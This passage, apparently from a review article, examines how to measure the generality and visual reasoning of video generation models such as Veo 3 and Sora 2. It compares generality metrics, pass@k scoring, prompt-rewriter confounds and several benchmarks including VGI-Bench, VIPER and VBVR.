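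The same eight scores can also give the opposite ranking. If B's correct answers were scattered evenly over all difficulties, as they might be if it were guessing, its spread would be 44.7 and its generality 0.022, slightly lower than A's. So similar scores across domains don't guarantee high generality on this measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a similar example, in which two agents have the same average on six tasks but one has much more even results. That agent fails every question of one type, including the easy ones, while the other reliably solves easy questions of all types. Grouping the questions into six tasks hid this difference.

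When they applied the measure to real results, it picked out specialists. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued or completed sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved hard sequences that fitted the pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. In another, 496 people solved 23 mazes, and about 13% of them did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones, suggesting that people can also be uneven within one kind of puzzle.

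This measure is the easiest of the four to use on a video generator, since it requires neither text answers nor a fixed list of abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to rats, orangutans and chess programs. A tester could give a video model mazes of increasing size and plot how its success rate falls. Covering many kinds of task is harder, because the tester must put mazes, segmentation and physics problems on one scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on features of the task, such as its number of elements. They also allow scales based on how other agents perform, but a scale based on human results would count tasks that people find easy as easy for a video model too.

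Their formulas don't specify how to score problems that require text, so the result can depend almost entirely on a choice the tester makes before the test. Suppose a video generator solves every problem up to difficulty 40 when it can answer in video, but half the problems require text. If the tester leaves out the text problems, the generator has a capability of 40 and perfect generality. If the tester counts them as failures, its capability falls to 20 and its generality to 0.05.

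### Efficiency at learning new skills

None of these measures takes account of how a model came by its abilities. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this omission is serious. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalises poorly. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system has before it starts learning. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the test goes beyond what the system has already met. In outline, each task contributes

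skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over all the tasks in its scope. The formal version relies on algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No procedure can compute that length in every case, so in practice testers would have to approximate it.

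The scores of A and B are only the "skill" part of this formula. If the two models had the same priors, generalisation was equally difficult in every domain, and each model's experience was spread equally across the four domains, the model with less experience would rate higher, even if it was A, because their average skill is the same. Chollet's measure doesn't reward evenness as such. It would rate A much lower if A had reached its 95 after millions of practice questions than if it had done so after ten.

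*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. The same reservation applies to generality. A model that took an enormous amount of data to learn a thousand useful skills is still general in the sense that matters to most users and regulators. But Chollet's measure has an advantage for judging video models, because it gives more credit for success on tasks that are new to the model.

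Without access to the training data, however, outsiders mostly can't test a commercial video generator on this measure. Nobody outside Google can estimate how much maze footage went into training Veo 3. Chollet also regards skill as the output of intelligence, so testing a finished video generator's fixed skills might measure the training process more than the generator. The result also depends on which tasks are in scope. Chollet argues that tests of general AI should take human intelligence as their benchmark, and a scope chosen on that basis would probably include tasks that need answers in words, on which a video generator would score zero.

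### When a model cannot give the required form of answer

A tester who gives a video generator a written exam can record a failure, record no result, or exclude the exam from the test. Suppose A is a video generator that scored 95 on visual tasks, and scored 5 in the other domains only because those tests required text.

Counting the other three domains as failures is reasonable if the tester wants to know what a customer can do with A today. A customer who needs a written report gets nothing useful from A, whatever it may have learned in training. But the low scores could be misread as proof that the model lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, and scoring methods that penalize weak results make this problem worse. If A scored zero instead of 5 in just one of those domains, its geometric mean would fall from 10.4 to zero.

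Dropping the three domains would give A an average of 95, and any specialist could look like an excellent generalist this way. It is better to record the three scores as missing and report the range of possible averages. With one known score of 95 and three unknown scores between 0 and 100, A's true average is somewhere between 23.75 and 98.75. The range is this wide because A has been tested in only one of the four domains.

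Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the form of the answer. Sora 2 scored 12 percentage points higher on visual puzzles when its answer was taken from the frames rather than the soundtrack, which suggests that this change can make a real difference. But it also makes comparison with people harder. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, including the same form of response. Very few people could answer a geometry question by producing an eight-second video, so a comparison under those conditions might make the generator look superhuman at geometry when it is only good at making video.

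Another option is to attach a language model that writes the answers. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that this is like saying a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are sometimes stricter, switching off external tools such as internet search when they test memory. Testing the whole system makes sense for a product such as Veo, but it can be badly misleading about whether video models themselves are general, as Wan 2.5's dependence on its prompt rewriter shows.

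### The objection to human-based lists

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both take their lists from research on people. Critics can object that such lists penalise a system for being unlike a person. A model might get no credit for valuable abilities that no human test covers, and lose marks for lacking abilities it doesn't need.

Burnell and colleagues divide generation into text, audio, actions and internal thoughts. Images and video appear only as one form that thoughts might take, so the list has no separate category for what video generators do best. Burnell and colleagues mention native image generation as something AI systems can do and people can't. But they include the direct reading of text as data because it is so central to today's systems and to society, even though they say it also has no direct equivalent in people. This makes an exception for a non-human ability of language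 models, and a similar exception for video generators would be easy to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues made one when they gave image and video generation 3 points, on the grounds that turning abstract concepts into new images is an important part of intelligence in the modern era.

The main reply is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any other list would be guesswork. Burnell and colleagues add that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. They describe the list as a starting point and expect later versions to cover abilities that people lack. Chollet goes further and argues that a measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to some range of tasks, so no list can be neutral.

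The reply is convincing if the question is whether a model is an AGI, since the usual definitions of AGI refer to people. It is much less convincing if the question is whether a video generator is a general-purpose model, because a system can serve hundreds of distinct purposes and still be hopeless at social cognition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that generality can be measured without a list of human abilities, but someone still has to choose the tasks. A tester who chose only visual tasks would make a video generator look far more general than a tester who chose from the whole range of office work.

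## Whether prompting alone shows that a video model is general

The best-known argument that a video generator is general uses only visual tasks, so it concerns only generality within vision. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 with prompts alone, and from the results they predict that video models will become general-purpose models for vision, as large language models did for text in the years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

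### A survey of 62 tasks

The survey covered 744 of the study's videos, 12 for each task, and the team itself judged how many succeeded. All 12 videos succeeded at sharpening a blurred photograph, as did another 12 at showing a pair of robot hands opening a jar. Only one of 12 correctly added colour to a black-and-white picture, and only one of another 12 popped numbered bubbles in the right order. The median success rate was 11 out of 12 for perception tasks, but only 4 out of 12 for reasoning tasks, which include puzzles and navigation.

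The rates also depend on what the judges would accept. In one task, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person did this with a tool in 11 clips, but in 10 of those, something passed through the glass.

The figure of 62 leaves out the tasks that Veo 3 never managed, so it is not a pass rate. Wiedemer and colleagues list 16 kinds of failure cases separately, including tying a knot, folding laundry, finding a word in a grid of letters and shading a picture by distance. Twelve clips is also a small sample, since one success in 12 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. The team presents the survey as a rough estimate and ran larger tests on seven tasks.

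### Seven tasks with scores

The larger tests used 17,640 videos, nearly half of them for maze tasks, and most of these tests compared Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2. The table gives the main results for six of the seven tasks.

| Task | Test material | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 50 photographs | 0.77, best of ten clips | Specialist: 0.90 |
| Segmentation | 50 photographs with one to three large objects | 0.74, best frame in ten clips | Nano Banana, Google's image editor: 0.73 |
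| Lining up every animal in a picture | 54 pictures of one to nine animals | Up to 93% at pass@10 | Guessing the number: 69% |
| 5×5 mazes | 50 mazes | 78% at pass@10 | Veo 2: 14% |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | 25 shapes, 25 random patterns | 48% and 68% on one attempt, best prompt | Worst prompt: 8% and 4% |
| Analogies using rotation or reflection | 50 of each | Below 33% on one attempt | Guessing: 33% |

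In the seventh task, photo editing, Veo 3 preserved detail well but tended to move the camera or animate people unprompted.

The edge score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the true edges and draws fewer false ones. Veo 3 lost marks for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators hadn't traced, so it is probably closer to the specialist than their scores in the table indicate. The segmentation score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one. Veo 3 roughly matched Nano Banana on this score but did worse than SAM 2, a version of Segment Anything.

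The "best frame" is the frame of a clip that comes closest to the right answer. An eight-second clip has 192 frames, so ten clips give the scorer 1,920 images to choose from for each photograph, and choosing the best one requires the answer key. Wiedemer and colleagues describe the best-frame score as a ceiling, because nobody knows in advance which frame is best, and they also report the last-frame score where they can. The last-frame score can understate what Veo can do, since Veo tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task. The team suggests asking for a glowing red dot when the goal is reached, or adding something harmless that can keep moving, such as a spinning colour wheel. Both are workable, but the user must first know how the model tends to behave.

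Veo 3's clearest weakness is on analogy problems. Each problem shows an object before and after a change, and Veo 3 has to apply the same change to another object. It could do this for colour and size, but it did worse than guessing on rotation and reflection, and taking a majority vote over more clips lowered its score further. Random errors would tend to cancel out in a vote, but Veo 3 repeatedly rotated or reflected the object along the wrong axis.

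### What ten attempts do to a maze score

If attempts are independent and all the mazes are equally hard, Veo 3's pass@10 of 78% on 5×5 mazes corresponds to a 14% success rate on a single attempt. On the same assumptions, the formula given earlier converts Veo 2's pass@10 of 14% to a single-attempt success rate of about 1.5%.

Real mazes vary in difficulty, which lowers pass@10 for any given average success rate because extra attempts add little on mazes that are easy or nearly impossible. The lowest average consistent with a pass@10 of 78% is therefore 14%, provided that attempts at the same maze are independent. The highest is 78%, which would mean that Veo 3 always solved the same 39 mazes and never solved the other 11. If Veo 3 instead succeeded on 60% of attempts at three-fifths of the mazes and 6% of attempts at the rest, its pass@10 would still be 78%, but it would succeed on 38% of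 single attempts.

Wiedemer and colleagues plot their pass@1 figure for these mazes but don't state the number. The closest rate in their text is for a different maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. Veo 3 solved it in 2 of 12 clips (17%). A later benchmark, *MMGR* (2025), gives Veo 3 an overall score of 42% on mazes from 3×3 to 5×5. If Veo 3 had a 42% chance of solving any given maze on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time. The two tests use different mazes and scoring, but together they suggest that Veo 3 fails a few mazes almost every time, and that 14% is too low an estimate of its success rate on a single attempt.

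A high pass@10 means much less when there are only a few possible answers. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a ball rolls down a set of ramps into one of three buckets. Guessing would solve 33% of these problems in one attempt and 98% within ten. In the animal test in the table above, a model that guessed a number from one to nine would reach 69% within ten attempts, so Veo 3's 93% is weaker evidence of ability than it appears. The maze result is better evidence because guessing is much less likely to produce a valid route.

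A program can also check routes and discard the failures, so pass@10 is a fair measure of what someone could build with Veo 3 and a route checker. Many tasks have no such checker, and the usual substitute, a majority vote, helps much less. On the ball test, voting over 20 clips raised the score of Veo 3.1, a newer version, from 41.3% to 50.0%.

### The language model that rewrites the prompts

Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that the prompt rewriter, not the video model, solved the Sudoku. The numbers were in the picture, not in the written instruction, so the rewriter could have solved it only if it received the picture. In that case, it might have solved other puzzles too.

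To check whether a language model was solving the tasks for Veo 3, the team testing it gave pictures from three key tasks (robot navigation, mazes and symmetry) to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images. Gemini could not reliably solve them, which is reasonable evidence that a language model did not supply the maze routes. That evidence is limited, because Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when the team typed the maze out as text. Gemini's difficulty was with reading the picture, and a newer language model used to rewrite Veo 3's prompts might not have that difficulty. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 96% of the ball problems correctly from the original sketches, so on that test the same control could no longer rule out help from a language model.

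The control also covers only three tasks. That gap hardly matters for segmentation and deblurring, because a written prompt can't specify where each pixel of a parrot's outline should go, so the video model must largely do this work itself. The doubt is greatest for tasks like the walnut one, where a short sentence would give away most of the solution. A language model could easily have written "the person lifts it out with tongs", and the video model could then have shown this badly.

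Turning the rewriter off would be a more direct test. When Tong and colleagues turned it off for Wan 2.5, the accuracy of the model's written answers on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures, fell from 47% to 2%. This is harder to do with Veo 3, because Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* gives instructions only for Veo 2. According to the same page, users get the rewritten prompt back only if their own was under 30 words, and the maze prompt was several times longer.

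The rewriter's share of the work matters for the comparison with GPT-3, which is about what a *video* model learns from video.

### Competence and performance

Veo 3's symmetry scores varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. The model completed 68% of the random patterns when the prompt told it to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis. It completed 4% when the prompt asked for a smooth, realistic animation that fills in the grid, and 8% when the prompt began by calling the model a master symmetry solver.

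Wiedemer and colleagues do not dispute this. They point out that language models are sensitive to wording too, and they describe their own results as best-effort estimates with carefully chosen prompts. They also draw on a distinction from psychology between *performance*, how well someone does on a particular test, and *competence*, the underlying ability. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a fish, whose swimming speed should be tested in water, not on land.

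The claim that the scores are a lower bound follows from this distinction. Let *s*(*q*) be the model's success rate with prompt *q*, which includes both the words and the picture. If competence is the success rate with the best possible prompt, then

*s*(*q*) ≤ max *s*(*q*′),

where the maximum is over every prompt *q*′ that poses the same problem. Any one prompt can only match or underestimate the model's competence.

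This is correct, but only if both scores are measured the same way. If *s* is a best-of-ten score, the inequality gives a lower bound on the highest best-of-ten score any prompt could achieve, but doesn't show how often a single clip will be right. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the best of several attempts with the answer key as an upper bound that no practical checker can exceed. So a pass@10 score may understate what Veo 3 could do with a better prompt and also overstate what a user will get from it.

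A researcher can also blame any failure on the prompt. The ball test shows how to avoid this problem. Geirhos and colleagues had an image editor turn the black lines into wooden shelves and the white circle into a red billiard ball, and checked that this had not made the problems easier. Veo 3.1's score rose from 41.3% to 59.3%. Versions that looked three-dimensional but had unnatural textures made no significant difference for most models, so the improvement seems to come from realism rather than depth.

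They also found a likely reason. In a separate test with moving objects, human raters judged whether the objects in each clip kept their shape and did not disappear. None of the clips made from abstract drawings passed, compared with 59% of those made from fully realistic scenes. If the ball disappears halfway down the ramp, the answer will be wrong whatever the model has learned about ramps. This is good evidence that the tests with sketches underestimated Veo 3.1, because the researchers changed one thing, had a control, and had a likely explanation for the result. Even so, 59.3% is not a high score when there are three buckets to choose from.

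The same methods can provide evidence that a model lacks an ability. Geirhos and colleagues had a language model propose 20 alternative prompts and 20 alternative pictures for several tasks. On sorting three numbers, the best new prompt raised Veo 3.1's success rate from 4% to 86%. On connecting dots of the same colour, its success rate started about as low and stayed low with every alternative. A single failure is weak evidence, but repeated failure despite 40 reasonable changes to the prompt or picture is fairly strong evidence that the model can't currently do the task. Veo 3's errors on rotation and reflection are similarly strong evidence because they were consistent.

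### The analogy with GPT-3

GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions in response to a prompt, and its successors replaced most of the separate models that people had built for those jobs. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the same to happen in vision. Their argument has three premises:

1. Language models became general because developers trained large generative models on web-scale data, and developers now train video models in the same way.
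2. The language models had a broad range of abilities that nobody had explicitly trained them for, and so does Veo 3.
3. Video models are improving fast.

They conclude that video models will become general-purpose models for vision.

No experiment in the study tests the first premise. It is broadly true, but it may leave out part of what made language models general. Much of the text on the web is people explaining, translating and answering questions, whereas most video only records what things look like. If language models became general partly because of what is in text, the same training approach could produce less general models when applied to video.

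The data support half of the second premise. Veo 3 has a broad range of visual abilities, at least by the team's loose standard of one success in 12 attempts. It is less certain that the model was untrained for them. Google may not have set out to teach it segmentation, but its training footage may still have contained many examples of something similar. Veo 3's segmentation score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, which the team suggests is because green screens are common in video. The analogy can still hold, since GPT-3 also learned to translate from web pages that contained translations. But possible exposure to similar examples in training weakens the case that Veo 3 succeeds on unfamiliar tasks, which is a separate criterion for generality.

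The third premise has good support over a short period. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 five months later, and the maze score rose from 14% to 78% between them. This compares only two versions from one company, but there has been progress since. On the original ball sketches, Gemini Omni Flash scored 56.3%, against 41.3% for Veo 3.1.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion, because the history of only one other technology is used to predict the future of this one. Wiedemer and colleagues seem to have become slightly more cautious about it. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they concluded that video models "are on a path" to becoming generalist vision models, but the wording in the version on the ICML website is "may be on a path".

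Specialist models still outperform Veo 3, which is an obvious objection to calling it general. "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" replies that GPT-3 also did much worse than fine-tuned models on many tasks, yet language models still became the standard approach. It adds that Veo 3 has not had the further training that made language models follow instructions well, and that its best result in ten attempts (pass@10) is consistently better than its result in one (pass@1), with no sign of levelling off. The GPT-3 comparison shows that trailing specialists early on does not rule out later success. The pass@10 argument is weaker, because the best of ten attempts can never be worse than the first. And if Veo 3 needs further training to match specialists, prompting alone has not shown that it can.

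Cost is another objection. Geirhos and colleagues put the price of one Veo 3.1 clip at $3.20, so ten attempts at outlining the objects in a single photograph would cost $32. Wiedemer and colleagues reply that the price of a given level of language-model performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year. The software developer Simon Willison, who finds their overall case very convincing, calculates that a million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in 2022 and $0.05 with OpenAI's later GPT-5 Nano, a 1,200-fold drop. The same drop would bring the ten clips below three cents. That would be cheap enough for many uses, though probably not for a camera processing many frames every second.

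### Showing the model examples

GPT-3 was notable above all for *in-context learning*, the ability to follow a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt without retraining. The 2025 study of Veo 3 mainly tested instructions without examples. In November 2026, Hochlehnert and colleagues, including three of the Veo 3 study's authors, compared such results to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and wrote that image and video generation had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment". They then tested whether Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 could learn from examples.

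They make no assumptions about what was in the training data. Instead they invented some tasks, including a recolouring rule that a model is very unlikely to have met. For each pixel with red, green and blue values *r*, *g* and *b* between 0 and 255, the new values are

*r*′ = 255 − *b*, *g*′ = *g*, *b*′ = (*r* + 128) mod 256.

When the prompt only explained the rule in words, Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had returned the picture unchanged. Adding a single example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements tested for still images, and using four examples reduced it further in 28.

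This is the most direct evidence so far on whether written instructions are enough, and here they were not. It also suggests that current models can learn something new from examples, though how much is less clear. An example of the finished result helped almost as much as a before-and-after pair, even though a finished picture alone can't reveal the rule. Much of the benefit from the first example may therefore come from seeing what the output should look like. The further improvement with four examples is better evidence that the model was working out the rule, but it is not conclusive.

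Examples also helped with colouring each surface according to the direction it faces, one of Veo 3's listed failures. Colour conventions like this are hard to describe in words, and one example greatly reduced both models' errors. Depth estimation improved less. On 50 visual reasoning tasks, the error fell only slightly, and the result with five examples was statistically hard to distinguish from that with none. Hochlehnert and colleagues state that neither model yet rivals specialists.

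Both models can be shown examples only because they accept text, images and video together in one prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video would learn the same way.

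## Tests of reasoning in generated video

In a generated video of a maze, a circle can end up at the goal even if it passed through a wall on the way. A reasonable definition of reasoning in video therefore requires a model to reach the goal through valid intermediate steps, so a plausible final frame isn't enough.

Wiedemer and colleagues use "chain-of-frames" to describe a video model working through a problem step by step in successive frames, by analogy with chain of thought, the steps a language model writes out before its answer. The analogy is loose because a language model's earlier steps can help with later ones, while most video models generate all the frames of a clip together. The frames may therefore show a solution without being how the model found it.

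### How scoring rules change the result

In *V-ReasonBench*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) score only the last frame of each generated video. They argue that this frame contains the model's answer, and that checking every step takes a lot of work and often gives ambiguous results. The 326 problems include sudoku, arithmetic and predicting whether a block will slide down a slope. A model passes a problem if at least one of its five clips ends correctly. Sora 2 did best of six models, averaging 44% across four categories, and Veo 3.1 averaged 24%.

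Six human examiners, who also judged only the last frame, agreed with 97% of the automatic decisions. This shows that the benchmark grades last frames accurately, but not that the last frame is the right thing to grade.

Scoring only the last frame suits arithmetic, where only the answer matters, but on other tasks the score can be too high or too low. Some of Sora 2's clips end in colour bars or a black screen, which hides any correct answer shown earlier. On one puzzle, Tong and colleagues measured 56% accuracy from the last frame and 68% from a majority vote over frames throughout the clip. A vote over five clips raised accuracy to 90%.

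The opposite error, counting a clip as correct because its last frame is right when earlier steps are wrong, can be larger. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Beyond the Last Frame*) tested two models on 50 selected problems in which the steps matter, with one clip per problem from each model. Sora 2 was right 70% of the time and Veo 3.1 66% when judged by the last frame, but only 24% and 30% when judged by the whole clip. The gap would probably be smaller on a random selection of problems.

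The full *VIPER* benchmark has 309 problems. An AI judge (GPT-5) checks one frame per second of each clip, and the clip passes only if at least one of these frames shows the goal achieved and none of them breaks a rule. Sora 2 passed 23% of the time and Veo 3.1 passed 20%. These figures depend on the sampling rate. Veo 3.1 scored 28% with one frame every two seconds and 15% with two frames every second, because checking fewer frames can miss brief violations.

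All-or-nothing scoring can hide partial success. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Sora 2 produced an exactly correct grid only 1.3% of the time, but when Tong and colleagues reviewed 100 of its attempts by hand, they rated another 14 as mostly correct. He and colleagues therefore give partial credit in VGI-Bench. Their AI judge first rates how far the clip got towards the goal, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then goes through a checklist of rules for the task and counts violations. An item with *x* violations earns 1/(*x* + 1), and the final score is

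score = progress towards the goal × average of 1/(*x* + 1) over the checklist.

The multiplication prevents a motionless clip, which breaks very few rules, from scoring well.

The maze checklist has five items: the layout stays the same, the toy car stays in the corridors, its motion is continuous with no duplicate cars, it turns at junctions, and it stops on the red goal square. Suppose the car drives correctly to the goal, but a wall vanishes and returns once along the way, and on two occasions a second car appears briefly. The layout item has one violation and earns 1/2. The motion item has two and earns 1/3. The other three earn 1 each, so the checklist average is

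(1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.77.

The car reached the goal, so its progress is 1 and the final score is 1 × 0.77, or 77 out of 100. If the car had stopped halfway, its progress would be 0.5 and the last checklist item would score only 1/2. The checklist average would fall to 0.67 and the final score to 33.

The clip that scored 77 would pass under last-frame scoring, but it would fail under Li and colleagues' rule if a sampled frame showed one of the faults. Partial-credit scores are useful for comparing models that rarely get everything right, but they are easy to mistake for success rates.

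### What VGI-Bench found

Each of the 810 problems in VGI-Bench has a realistic-looking starting picture and a prompt with the goal and the rules. The 27 tasks include folding a flat net into a solid, solving the Tower of Hanoi, and packing a bag with only the items that fit and won't spill. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and the solutions fit into clips of five to ten seconds. To save money, He and colleagues tested nine video models on half of the problems.

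Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0. It scored 61 on arranging and selecting objects, 56 on physical manipulation, and 45 on both puzzles with explicit rules and tasks that depend on how a scene changes over time. MiniMax H3 did better on the puzzles, with 51. Across models, the weakest skills were tracking how things are connected, as in untying a knot, and tracking changes over time. Only three tasks test each of these skills, so the ranking of skills is rough.

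The success rate is much lower than 51%. Seedance 2.0 produced a clip that fully reached the goal and broke no rule 14.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for MiniMax H3 and 5.3% for Veo 3.1. People solved 97.1% of the problems.

The human score shows that the problems are clear and solvable, but it exaggerates the gap in reasoning between people and video models. The people tested were co-authors on the study, and they answered by marking the picture or explaining their solution aloud. They passed if they substantially achieved the objective. A video model loses marks if it makes a disc vanish in the Tower of Hanoi, an error that someone describing the moves can't make.

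The score of 51.0 also doesn't measure how much of visual reasoning Seedance 2.0 has mastered. The team tried easy examples of each candidate task on several leading models, and accepted the task only if at least one model succeeded and at least one failed. This is sensible for comparing models, since tasks that all of them pass or all of them fail reveal no differences, but it excludes those tasks from the score. Suppose that of 100 possible tasks, every model could do 10 and none could do 60. The remaining 30 would enter the benchmark, and a model that scored 51 on them would average about 25 over all 100. If every model could do 60 and none could do 10, a model with the same benchmark score would average about 75.

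The results, from August 2026, also don't cover Gemini Omni, Kling 4.0 or Seedance 2.5, which may do better.

### Whether models use their intermediate steps

To test whether video models correct wrong solutions while generating a clip, He and colleagues decoded unfinished clips at several points in the 40 denoising steps and compared each with the next. They made 702 comparisons across 117 problems and four open models. Only two showed a wrong solution changing to a right one, both within the first four steps. About 95 showed one wrong solution replacing another. In the second half of denoising, the visible solution stayed the same 91% of the time.

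These models seem to determine the answer early and use the remaining steps to refine how it looks. The evidence is weaker for the best commercial models, which couldn't be inspected in this way. Open models also solve few of these problems, so any change of answer was likely to produce another wrong one.

The best evidence that intermediate images can help comes from SenseNova-U1, a model that can alternate text with still images. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on solutions to visual puzzles. It scored 0.638 out of 1 when the training solutions included several intermediate images and written explanations. Replacing the explanations with meaningless placeholders barely changed the score (0.629), but cutting each solution to a single image lowered it to 0.527. In a separate test on the fully trained model, adding noise to its intermediate images cut its score to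 0.190. Some of that drop may come from giving the model images unlike any it had seen. The training comparison doesn't have this problem, so the images evidently helped, but an ordinary video generator may not use its frames in the same way.

Video isn't always the best format for visual puzzles either. Before any special training, the image model Nano Banana Pro scored 0.564 on the same benchmark, and the video model Seedance 2.0 scored 0.499. On some tasks, though, image models had to show only the final state. But after training on the same problems, the best video model scored 0.670, and the best model limited to still images without text scored 0.407. The advantage of video was clearest on tasks such as rotating a block, where a model has to track gradual changes.

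Tong and colleagues also found that a video model did better than language models on mazes. Sora 2 solved 13% of them, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering in text, solved none. Across all the study's visual tasks, however, Sora 2 averaged 40% and the three language models averaged between 41% and 44%.

### AI judges and programmed scorers

Most of these benchmarks rely on AI judges, which can give high scores for qualities that have little to do with reasoning. For *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 59 prompts in 12 categories, from tracing paths to reading charts and medical scans. The prompts specify a fixed camera, state what may change and avoid hinting at the answer. Each model generated six clips per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every clip from 0 to 4 on five qualities.

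Sora 2 had the highest average rating, 1.72. Guo and colleagues conclude from these ratings and their detailed review of Veo 3 that video models are not yet reliable reasoners on their own. Veo 3 could often handle short, simple sequences but failed on long routes with many branches and on strict geometric rules.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the averages are a poor measure of reasoning because they include visual stability. The first version of Kling scored 2.43 for visual stability and 0.01 for following the instructions, so stability made up about three-quarters of its total. Sora 2 scored only 0.59 for following the instructions.

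AI judges are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues had six of them score the same clips twice. Between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, depending on the judge, though none by more than about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions help a lot. The judge used by Li and colleagues generally agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time when it had a task-specific checklist, and only about 60% of the time without one. The VGI-Bench judge, which also has checklists, picked the same clip as human reviewers in 73% of paired comparisons.

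A program can instead check clips against a known solution. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), known as VBVR, does this for 100 test tasks. In one of them, a dot in a maze must collect a key and take it to the door of the same colour. The program awards 30% of the marks for moving through the maze, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the right door and 10% for doing these steps in the right order. Across all the tasks, people averaged 0.974 out of 1, while Sora 2 averaged 0.546 and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.480. The program always gives the same clip the same score, but this method works only for problems simple enough for a program to check.

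The table shows how Sora 2 did under six ways of scoring.

| Study | What earns credit | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* | Parts of the task, checked by a program | 0.546 out of 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | A correct last frame in at least one of five clips | 44% |
| Guo and colleagues | Five qualities, rated by an AI judge | 1.72 out of 4 |
| He and colleagues | Progress multiplied by rule-following | 36.7 out of 100 |
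| Li and colleagues | Goal reached, no violation in any sampled frame | 23% |
| He and colleagues, strict | Goal fully reached, no violation at all | 6.2% |

The studies use different problems, so differences in scoring explain only part of the spread in their results. But VGI-Bench's two results come from scoring the same clips in different ways, and one is about six times the other.

### Training video models on puzzles

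VBVR also supplies a million training clips, 10,000 for each of 100 tasks. Training on 500,000 of them raised the overall score of the open model Wan 2.2 from 0.371 to 0.685, above Sora 2's. Its score rose from 0.412 to 0.760 on new examples of the tasks in its training data, and from 0.329 to 0.610 on 50 kinds of task that the training left out. The overall score had already reached 0.689 after 200,000 clips, and the other 300,000 did not raise it further.

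Much of the improvement seems to be in control. The original Wan 2.2 often redrew the background or changed objects it should have left alone, which makes any solution invalid. The retrained version was better at changing only what the prompt asked it to, but it still sometimes reached the right answer by the wrong method. In a task that requires trying puzzle pieces one at a time, for example, it could imitate trial and error without following the real procedure.

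He and colleagues tested how well this training carries over to the realistic pictures of VGI-Bench. The score rose from 15 to 56 on tasks that closely resembled the training puzzles, from 18 to 35 on tasks with some resemblance, and from 29 to 35 on tasks with none. Two other models retrained on VBVR data also improved most on the closest matches, and one got slightly worse on the tasks with no resemblance. The training does carry over from line drawings to realistic scenes, but mostly for the same kinds of puzzle.

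Xu and colleagues tried training video models on more kinds of task, using a suite of 300 with 50 kept out of training. Wan 2.2's overall score rose from 0.182 to 0.670, and models trained on the suite also improved on seven outside benchmarks. But Wan 2.2 still did much better on familiar tasks (0.808) than on unfamiliar ones (0.532), where Seedance 2.0 scored 0.547 without this training. A weaker model can therefore learn to beat a stronger one on familiar tasks and still be no better than it on new ones, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately when judging generality.

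### Three explanations for failure

A model may fail one of these tests because it lacks the ability, because the picture looks unlike its training footage, or because the prompt is poor.

*Unfamiliar pictures.* This explanation matters most for benchmarks made of simple drawings. VBVR uses plain shapes so that lighting and texture won't cause failures, but plain drawings can cause failures too, as the ball test of Geirhos and colleagues showed. When He and colleagues made line-art versions of seven tasks, the ranking of five models changed, and the open models were the most sensitive to the switch. Low scores on drawn puzzles therefore probably understate what the models can do. Unfamiliar pictures can't explain most of the failures on VGI-Bench, where the pictures look realistic and the best model fully succeeds only 14% of the time.

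More explicit prompts raised Veo 3.1's score on *VIPER* only from 20.3% to 22.7%. These prompts stated the unwritten rules of each task, such as not crossing the walls of a maze. The score rose from 20% to 31% on mazes and board games but fell slightly on planning tasks.

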